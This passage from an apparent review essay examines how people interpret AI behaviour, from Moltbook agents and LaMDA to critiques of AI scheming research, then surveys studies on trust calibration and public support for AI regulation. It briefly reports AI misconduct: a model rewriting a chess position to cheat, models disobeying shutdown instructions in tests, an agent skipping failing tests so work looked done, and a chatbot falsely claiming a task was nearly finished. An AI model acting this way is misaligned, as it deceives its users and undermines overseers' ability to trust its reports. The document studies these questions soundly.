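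Other agents could be misclassified even without a shutdown. An agent that woke on schedule but posted only half the time, at random, would score about 0.7. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that ChatGPT's web agent sends its requests in short bursts separated by long pauses because of how it works. That study measured seconds within a browsing session, not hours between posts, but it shows that irregular timing doesn't require a human. Conversely, an owner could make an agent appear autonomous by scheduling prompts every four hours.

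Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin, which would have provided the best test. The timing classes were also unrelated to promotional wording and to the kind of Twitter account that owned the agent, two other possible signs of human involvement. Even a correct classification shows only that somebody prompted the agent, not what they told it, because an owner who types "post something now" leaves the same trace as one who dictates every word.

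Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that nobody can tell from the outside whether an agent wrote a particular post on its own initiative, because its owner could have given private instructions that would produce the same text at the same time. The one exception they allow is a post that reacts to news faster than a person could have typed instructions. They think researchers can still find differences between large groups of agents, and compared accounts with verified owners and good reputations to accounts without them. The first group posted less regularly, which they describe as more spontaneous. Li would take the same pattern as a sign of human influence.

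The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Zerhoudi and colleagues show that we can't be certain what explains a single post without seeing the agent's instructions, but timing could still make one explanation more likely than the other. Li's evidence supports the modest conclusion that people contributed to much of what made Moltbook famous, but it doesn't support precise figures for how much.

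### What an autonomous post would show

Kahn points out that language models learn from a great deal of science fiction, and from Reddit, where people often ask to continue a conversation in private. Even if an agent on a Reddit-like site for bots asked for a private channel without any prompting, it could be writing the sort of thing a bot in that position would write, rather than following a plan that requires secrecy.

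Alexander proposes asking whether the agents' posts have real causes and effects, and setting aside what the agents feel. If an agent complains about its work on a cryptocurrency site, is it doing that work, and does it avoid similar jobs later? If a religion forbids agents to use software on the Sabbath, do they stop? One agent thanked another for a better way of working and said it used to spend weeks debating designs. Alexander noticed that this couldn't be true, because such agents had existed for only a few weeks and none could think about a design for that long.

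Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents on Moltbook barely changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. This makes it less likely that agents were converting one another to Crustafarianism, and more likely that many of them had similar models or instructions. However, the researchers assumed that no humans were involved, so the agents' owners may have caused some of the lack of change they measured.

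### Facebook's bots and LaMDA

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech used reinforcement learning to train chatbots to negotiate with each other over books, hats and balls. The bots weren't rewarded for sticking to English, so they drifted into a shorthand. One wrote "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and the other bot could have the rest. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". According to Kahn, the researchers had only changed the set-up, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people.

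Dhruv Batra, one of those researchers, told Kahn that Moltbook felt like a repeat, with people again seeing intentions in things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". The press was wrong about the panic, but the Facebook bots really had developed a shorthand that people couldn't easily read, and other researchers have since seen agents invent such codes when they have to cooperate. Moltbook's agents, by contrast, were models whose training had ended, so any secret language there would need a different explanation.

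Blake Lemoine's case is harder to blame on the press. In June 2022, Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and published a long conversation with it. According to the transcript, the conversation was assembled from several chat sessions, and the human side was edited for readability. At one point Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. A model that produces plausible replies could well agree, whether or not it felt anything. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him.

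Readers of that transcript could at least see roughly what Lemoine had asked, but anyone who saw only a screenshot of LaMDA's answers would not have known that the idea came from him.

### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, argue that researchers can make similar mistakes. They compare some studies of AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

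Washoe, a chimpanzee and the most famous of the signing apes, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Many people took this as an invented name. But her trainers had raised her like a child, and they recorded her most impressive signs without calculating how often such pairs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every session and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

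Summerfield and colleagues criticise scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in terms that go beyond the evidence. For instance, in one study of models cheating at chess, researchers counted some unexpected moves as cheating because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also just have played badly. The researchers inferred planning from surprising behaviour, as laypeople do. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the same study had good evidence that one model cheated, since it often rewrote the position on the board.

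In some tests, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions in a menacing story, such as finishing a task and shutting itself down, and report that it sometimes disobeys the second. As a control, they could give it equally conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it followed these just as inconsistently, its behaviour in the shutdown story would be little evidence of a wish to survive.

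Several researchers replied through Transformer. Ryan Greenblatt objected to the critique grouping his work with weaker studies, since the institute's own researchers had noted its strong control condition. Sören Mindermann thought the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading suggests. He agreed that machine-learning researchers need more training in designing experiments, but argued that AI changes too fast for the field to do without quicker, rougher studies. Lynch defended shocking demonstrations as a way to educate people about risks, and said the models in his test could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said they had made it very clear that the test did not represent normal use, and that researchers aren't necessarily to blame when others misread their results.

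These replies are persuasive about what models can do, but a test like Lynch's can't show how often a model would misbehave without the researchers' efforts, which is what most headline readers want to know. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, similarly told Transformer that researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely.

The critique then reached the public without its own caveats. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed it showed that the tests used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Summerfield and colleagues had written that their criticisms did not apply to every study, and that they wanted better methods because the risks deserve to be taken seriously.

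### Dismissing too much

People fooled by one story may dismiss the next even if it is true. Kasparov made a similar mistake when he suggested that people were choosing Deep Blue's moves.

Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, declared that "everything about Moltbook is hype". Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes a developer of agent systems who says that nothing happens there "without explicit human direction". A person does set up each agent, but that doesn't mean a person wrote or asked for each post. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Alexander reports that he let his own agent take part and that its comments resembled the others. He adds that there were too many comments, posted too quickly, for people to have typed them all. *Autoreflection* (2026) finds some of the replies substantial, though it also cites a study that classed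 88.8% of comments as shallow.

Kahn points out that an agent that is only playing a part can still do real harm if it has access to somebody's files and accounts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) mentions documented cases in which agents that could edit their own personality files drifted into hostile behaviour.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed unauthorised access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, during its tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the lessons the institute drew, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The account came from the organisation that ran the tests, which had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing failure of its own, whereas a screenshot describing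 the same incident could have sounded like another Moltbook story.

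## Trust in AI and how well it matches performance

People who use AI must repeatedly decide whether to act on its answers, usually without knowing which ones are right, whereas someone reading a story about AI can believe or dismiss it without acting on it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the attitude of someone who expects a system to do a job well and is willing to depend on it. Reliance is an act, such as sending a chatbot's email without rereading it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) draws on older theories that people use trust to decide when to rely on something under uncertainty. But people can rely on things they don't much trust. In Tully and colleagues' research, for example, less knowledgeable participants feared AI more but were slightly more open to using it.

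Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability. A simple measure is the share of answers the person accepts minus the share that are right. If a user accepts 90% of the answers from a system that is right 70% of the time on that task, the result is +20 points, which suggests overreliance.

This average conceals which answers the user accepted. Suppose the system gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. These three users all accept 90 of them:

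| What the user rejects | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ten wrong answers | 70 | 20 |
| Ten answers at random (on average) | 63 | 27 |
| Ten right answers | 60 | 30 |

Even a score of zero doesn't show that a user accepted the right answers. If 70 of the 100 answers are right, a user who accepts 70 might have accepted all the right ones, or all 30 wrong ones and only 40 right ones.

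The score also ignores how well the user would do without the system. Suppose a user can't tell the system's good answers from its bad ones and would be right only 40% of the time alone. If the user accepts all 100 answers, 70 are right. If the user accepts 70 at random and works out the other 30 alone, only about 49 + 12 = 61 are right, even though this strategy gets a perfect score.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

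The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers carry some information about whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether users could get the same information from the models' explanations. They showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, each with the model's usual explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

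The researchers used the AUC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants scored about 0.59 or 0.60.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only about half of them right. Someone used to a chatbot doing better on ordinary questions could reasonably have expected more. However, the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

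Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of how sure the model was. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may give explanations that are easier to judge, or more persuasive when wrong.

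### Giving up on a better forecaster

People can also rely on a machine too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. Participants forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. The person's forecasts were the participant's own in four studies and somebody else's in the other.

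In all but one study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see the results of the model's forecasts, the human forecasts, both, or neither. The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in those about airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, and even they generally chose it less often than people who had not seen its results.

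Seeing mistakes seems to have lowered participants' confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own results did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. Its forecasts of students' class rank, on a scale from 0 to 100, were off by about 23 points on average, and participants may have expected better. But they were wrong to bet instead on a person whose forecasts were off by about 27 points. That choice cost them money, so it is better evidence of overreaction than a fall in trust alone.

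People who haven't seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer its advice. In one of the experiments that Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

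weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

The average weight was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the earlier participants. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 with the algorithm and 149 with the earlier participants.

Both groups still gave the advice too little weight. Even if it had come from one random person, the best strategy would generally have been to average it with their own estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. It was the average of 415 people's guesses, so it should have received more. People can therefore prefer algorithms to human advisers and still underuse them.

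Logg and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with algorithm aversion. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen no results also chose the model more often than the human forecaster. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

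### From one AI to another

An algorithm's failure can also lower people's opinion of unrelated algorithms. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news article in which either an algorithm or a person working for the state of Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's care. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

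The researchers suggest that people generalise from an algorithm's failure because they think algorithms are more alike than people are. In another study, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing it. Participants who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised from failures just as much as the others.

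In one study, parents who had read about an algorithm's mistakes said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits if their own state used an algorithm. Their answers were about one point lower on a seven-point scale than those of parents who had read about a person's mistakes. The study asked about intentions, so it doesn't show that anyone would go without benefits.

Longoni and colleagues did not measure whether the performance of one state's algorithm predicts that of another's. They note that agencies often use different contractors, so their systems are unlikely to be similar. Generalising from one chatbot to another may be more justified, because many products now run on the same few language models.

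### Surprises and unrelated tasks

None of these experiments varied how surprising a success was, so they can't show whether an impressive surprise makes people rely on AI for unrelated tasks. The closest evidence comes from Biswas and colleagues, who found that people's estimates of an AI's accuracy partly carry over from one task to another. If their results apply, a brilliant itinerary that raises a user's estimate of an assistant's planning accuracy by 20 points would also raise their starting estimate for grammar by about six to eight points.

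Higher estimates of the assistant's accuracy would probably lead people to rely on it more, since these estimates were the main predictor of whether participants let it answer for them. Some of the link between tasks might come from general optimism about AI, because people inclined to trust automation started with higher estimates. The assistant's answers were also not meant to surprise participants.

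Chen and colleagues' companion video did not lead people to accept more of a model's answers. This suggests that how much people rely on a machine may depend less on whether they see a mind in it than on whether they expect it to be accurate.

It is also uncertain whether odd failures make people rely on AI too little. Parents lost more trust in the chatbot Dewey when its mistakes were strange, but this may have been justified. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study did rely too little on the forecasting model, but its errors were ordinary.

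### Failures that users miss or forgive

People can only react to mistakes they notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which AI agents do things their users did not expect or want. They then asked 73 experienced users to each rate descriptions of five of these. The failures the users considered most serious were also the ones they thought were hardest to notice.

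One of the 23 kinds of failure is close to specification gaming. For example, a user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. Only 4 of the 17 people who rated this kind of failure said they had experienced it. This failure may be rare, but it is also easy to miss, because the tests no longer fail and the work looks finished. Across the 23 kinds, people reported more experience with the failures they found easier to notice.

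People also don't always recall the failures they have experienced. When Mittal and colleagues asked for an example at the start, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure. Of the 16 people who later rated excessive flattery and apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it without prompting. The groups were small, and the researchers asked how noticeable failures seemed but didn't test whether people noticed them.

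Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) and found a similar gap in awareness. People were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems with how developers collected and used data.

People may keep using AI even after they notice it make a serious mistake. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. One business owner asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. She made the presentation herself but kept using AI because she felt it had helped her so much in the rest of her life.

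A medical student in the same study received investment advice that included an invented figure. He was annoyed but became no more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said.

These interviews show that people can keep relying on a system they know is unreliable, but they don't show how common this is. Beacock and colleagues recruited daily users, so they would have missed anyone who gave up on chatbots after a bad mistake. People can also keep using a chatbot without accepting everything it produces. If the business owner now checks its work earlier, her reliance may have become better calibrated even though she uses it as much as before.

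### Two formal models

Some researchers use mathematical models to work out how much harm misplaced reliance on AI could do. The results depend on the models' assumptions, so researchers need experiments to find out whether people behave as the models describe.

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) imagine a worker who divides limited effort among projects. As the AI improves, it makes sense for the worker to spend less effort on each project and finish more of them. A worker who overrates the AI spends too little effort on each project, so over some range, total successful work falls as the AI gets bigger and better. A worker who underrates the AI still gets more done as it improves, but the gains come more slowly.

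Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by METR in which experienced programmers misjudged how much AI tools helped them. They expected the tools to make them more than 20% faster and still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time, but they took 19% longer with the tools than without them. The experiment doesn't test the prediction that a better AI can make things worse, and the tools have since improved a great deal.

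Overreliance doesn't require any misjudgement in the model that Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, propose. A worker can do a task alone or give it to an AI, and can then check the AI's work and redo it after finding an error. If the worker delegates the task, the chance of success is:

P(success) = P(AI is right) + P(AI is wrong) × P(worker catches the error) × P(worker gets it right)

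In one illustration, a worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who delegates and catches half of the AI's errors succeeds about 78% of the time, while one who never checks succeeds only 65% of the time. To do as well as they would alone, workers who delegate have to catch about 38% of the AI's errors.

However, checking the AI's work takes effort, and the worker may care less about mistakes than the employer does. A worker who knows exactly how often the AI is wrong might therefore still choose not to check. The employer would see this as overreliance, but teaching the worker about the AI's accuracy would not fix it.

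### What might improve calibration

Making people more suspicious of AI is not enough. Accepting 70 answers instead of 90 would help the user from the first example only if most of the 20 newly rejected answers were wrong, or if the user had a better way to get them right.

Stating uncertainty helps people tell which answers to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues looked at cases in which an explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low. In these cases, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

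Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. Most did not know the subjects well. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

Models also can't always give a useful warning. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that a model may estimate its average error rate accurately without being able to identify which answers are wrong. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

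Feedback on each task helps, but slowly. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study underreacted to it. Most participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's study worked out which problems to give the AI, but they had seen 60 results. Few chatbot users get such clear feedback so often.

A less humanlike design may also help, since more of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants chose the best plan when the AI was described as a black box.

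Training seems to work better when it addresses the specific judgement people have to make. General knowledge of AI made no difference to how far Longoni and colleagues' participants generalised from a failure. But when the researchers told people that different states' algorithms had very little in common, the rating for a second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second person. This lesson was unusually direct, since it almost told participants what to conclude.

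Other measures increase reliance without improving people's judgement. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This helps when the algorithm forecasts better than they do, but it could also make them more comfortable with a bad one.

Participants in Longoni and colleagues' study rated a second algorithm as much less likely to fail if a person would make the final decision (4.30 compared with 5.39). Whether they were right depends on how many of the algorithm's mistakes that person would catch.

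## Perceived risk and public demand for oversight

People who can't check an AI system's work may want someone else to check it, and many want the government to make sure that happens. A surprising act by the system could lead to this demand in two steps. People who think the system is intelligent or has a mind might find it more dangerous, and people who find it dangerous might want stricter rules. Researchers have studied the second step much more than the first.

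### What Americans say about the danger

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points.

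*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People can hold this view without expecting AI to escape control, just as most drivers think working brakes are very important but few expect to crash.

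In another September poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". People can be very concerned about that possibility without thinking extinction is likely, since even a 1% chance can reasonably be very concerning. Fewer people think extinction is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from a few months earlier, in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

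Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because a person can worry about both dangers but worry more about one.

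None of these answers shows why people think AI might act on its own. A layperson who thinks the CoastRunners boat is cunning might fear autonomous agents, but so might an engineer who knows that the scoring rule alone sent the boat off course.

Pollsters have asked about surprise, but only at AI as a whole. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Respondents could give this answer without ever having seen an AI system behave unexpectedly.

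### From mind to fear

In *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), people who saw more of a mind in large language models tended to see less risk in AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing a mind in AI made people afraid. The finding comes from a 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey, in which 1,099 US adults rated the models on 14 capacities. The researchers averaged these ratings into an index of perceived mind. People with higher scores were also less inclined to agree that AI might harm them personally, other people in the United States or future generations.

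However, the index mixed very different capacities. It included being friendly with humans, upholding human values and keeping to goals that are safe for humans. Someone who thinks a chatbot has these qualities will naturally be less afraid of it. The index also included seeking power, having its own motivations and deciding its own goals. The researchers' analysis put these three in a separate group from the friendly qualities, but the researchers compared only the combined index with fear. People who think a chatbot seeks power could well be more frightened than average, and the combined index would hide this.

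Experiments give mixed results too. Describing an AI as more intelligent made it seem more dangerous in some of Myers and Everett's studies and less dangerous in others. In the survey comparing the public with AI researchers, most public respondents thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous, but they were judging an imagined AI rather than one they had used.

These results make sense if people consider both how likely a system is to harm them and how much damage it could do. Believing that a system is highly intelligent could then make one person more afraid and another less. Suppose someone expects intelligent machines to be kind, so learning that a system is highly intelligent makes them think it is half as likely to cause harm. If they also think it could do three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by half. If they think it could do only one and a half times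 as much, the expected harm falls by a quarter.

### Stories about catastrophe

People can also become afraid without first deciding that a machine is intelligent. In experiments published in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi exposed participants to narratives about AI as an existential risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that the narratives made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about the harm AI does now.

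The second finding suggests that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals from existing problems, although critics often say it does. The same article cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. They could be right even if Hoes and Gilardi are also right, because voters can worry about two problems at once, while a government has a limited number of officials to divide between them.

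What a text claims seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. Hou and colleagues changed readers' views with articles about AI disasters, but changing the wording mostly had no effect.

These experiments don't show whether the AI's mind makes a disaster story frightening. Researchers could test this by writing two versions of the same story. In one, an AI cuts off a city's electricity because it wants power over people. In the other, it does so because somebody told it to reduce electricity use and forgot to exempt hospitals. If both versions frightened readers equally, their fear would not depend on the AI's mind.

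### Jobs, bills and distrust

Many of the reasons people give for worrying about AI don't require it to have a mind. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). The share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who said he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock, a fear that requires him to believe only that the trucks will drive well.

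Majorities also told the Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would put their personal information at risk. People who fear fraud are worried about criminals, who can use a chatbot to write convincing messages whether or not it understands what it writes.

Some public worries about AI are about its data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, in a passage on data centres, describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. Rankings like this depend heavily on the list of answers the pollsters offer, but someone worried about an electricity bill clearly isn't inferring intelligence from an AI's surprising behaviour.

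People also distrust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 86% wanted to require the companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Distrust of these leaders would be reason enough to want such standards even if the technology were perfectly understood.

Quinnipiac published that poll after a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents. It found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. The warnings may have made people more afraid for human survival, but they don't seem to have changed this broader judgement much.

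### A choice between kinds of regulation

It is easy to support safety in a poll that mentions no alternative. To find out what people prefer when they have to choose, researchers can use a conjoint experiment, which asks people to pick between two options whose features vary at random. For example, a car maker might offer a cheap, slow, red car against an expensive, fast, blue one. Because the features are combined at random, the researchers can use thousands of such choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

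Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method for AI rules. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposed regulation had three features:

- It would strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
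- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each person chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, with three pairs each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short account of the benefits and risks.

People chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for governments over firms, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as strong.

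The 12 points somewhat understate the preference for safety. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. The result implies that when the aims differed, people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time.

Many participants may not have had strong opinions. They picked the proposal shown first 56% of the time, and this order effect was almost as large as the effect of the choice between safety and innovation. The random assignment of features keeps the order effect from distorting the averages. About 39% of participants also failed a demanding attention check, and those who passed it had slightly stronger preferences.

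The preference for safety was about the same for all three uses of AI. It was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weakest in China and India, where it fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers weighted the samples to match each population.

In a separate question, people rated how strongly they agreed that AI "requires regulation". The average was 5.28 out of 7, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

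### Unpredictable for whom

Lundgren and Tallberg found a stronger preference for safety among people who thought AI was unpredictable. They asked how predictable or unpredictable the consequences of AI are "for human society", not how predictably AI systems behave, so the finding does not directly link surprise at AI behaviour to political preferences.

Unpredictable behaviour and unpredictable consequences do not always occur together. A translation program that never does anything odd could still have unpredictable consequences for translators and the companies that employ them. The CoastRunners boat behaved very unpredictably, with no consequences for anyone outside the laboratory. Someone who has never heard of specification gaming might call AI's consequences unpredictable only because nobody knows what will happen to jobs.

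The experiment also doesn't show that seeing AI as unpredictable makes people want safety. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposals, so they can say that a safety aim caused people to choose a proposal more often, but they didn't randomly vary how unpredictable people thought AI was. The preference for safety was also stronger among people who saw AI as a risk and among those who expected it to affect them badly. These groups probably overlap a lot, and the researchers looked at each characteristic separately, so seeing AI as unpredictable may explain little beyond what the other two already explain.

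To test the link properly, researchers could show some participants a series of surprising acts by AI systems and others equally impressive but expected ones, then give everyone the same pairs of proposals.

### Risk, trust and slowing AI down

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) examined support for stronger measures, using the same 2023 survey in which people had rated the minds of language models. Three questions were about slowing AI development, and three were about bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. On scales from 1 to 7, average support was 4.79 for slowing AI down and 4.71 for the bans.

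The researchers measured perceived risk by combining the three questions about harm with one about human extinction. People agreed least that AI was likely to cause extinction (3.86) and most that it might harm future generations (5.07).

The table shows how each attitude was related to support, both as a correlation across everyone in the survey and as an adjusted figure. The adjusted figure is the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with a difference of one standard deviation in the attitude among people who are alike on the other three attitudes and on characteristics such as age, gender and income.

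| Attitude | Slowing AI: correlation | Slowing AI: adjusted | Bans: correlation | Bans: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for slowing AI down and for the bans. After adjustment, people whose perceived risk was 1.6 points higher on the seven-point scale supported slowing AI down by about 0.8 points more and the bans by about 1 point more.

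Bullock and colleagues also conclude that people who trust the government more are more supportive of regulation, but this is true only in the adjusted figures. People who trust governments also tend to trust AI and the companies that make it, which goes with less support for restrictions. Across the whole sample, the two tendencies cancel out. The researchers also measured trust in government partly with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person can believe without trusting them. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the adjusted figures fell to 0.08 for both kinds of measure.

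Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms or government and agreement that AI requires regulation. However, people who trusted their government were more inclined to want government authorities to write the rules. People who trusted technology firms were less inclined to want this, although they still slightly preferred the government.

The two studies are easier to reconcile given what they asked people to support. Someone can trust car makers and still want crash tests. People who trust AI companies can likewise agree that AI needs rules, but they have less reason to want the companies to slow down. The studies also took place more than two years apart, and Bullock and colleagues surveyed only Americans.

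Both teams found that people who saw more risk in AI wanted more regulation, but neither can say which came first. People who want to slow AI down because it threatens their jobs might be more willing to agree with a survey statement that AI is harmful. Other opinions matter too. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such role for political orientation, but they measured it by views on economic questions such as income equality, whereas the German survey used voting intentions.

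### Perceived risk and military AI

People who think a technology is dangerous may also want their own side to have it. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

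The researchers measured perceived risk by asking whether AI would cause widespread unemployment, take away people's control over their lives, help political parties manipulate voters and threaten humanity's existence. People who saw more risk were slightly more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Among people who were similar in other respects, including how much benefit they saw in AI, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support on the seven-point scale. Each extra point of perceived benefit went with 0.45 points more support.

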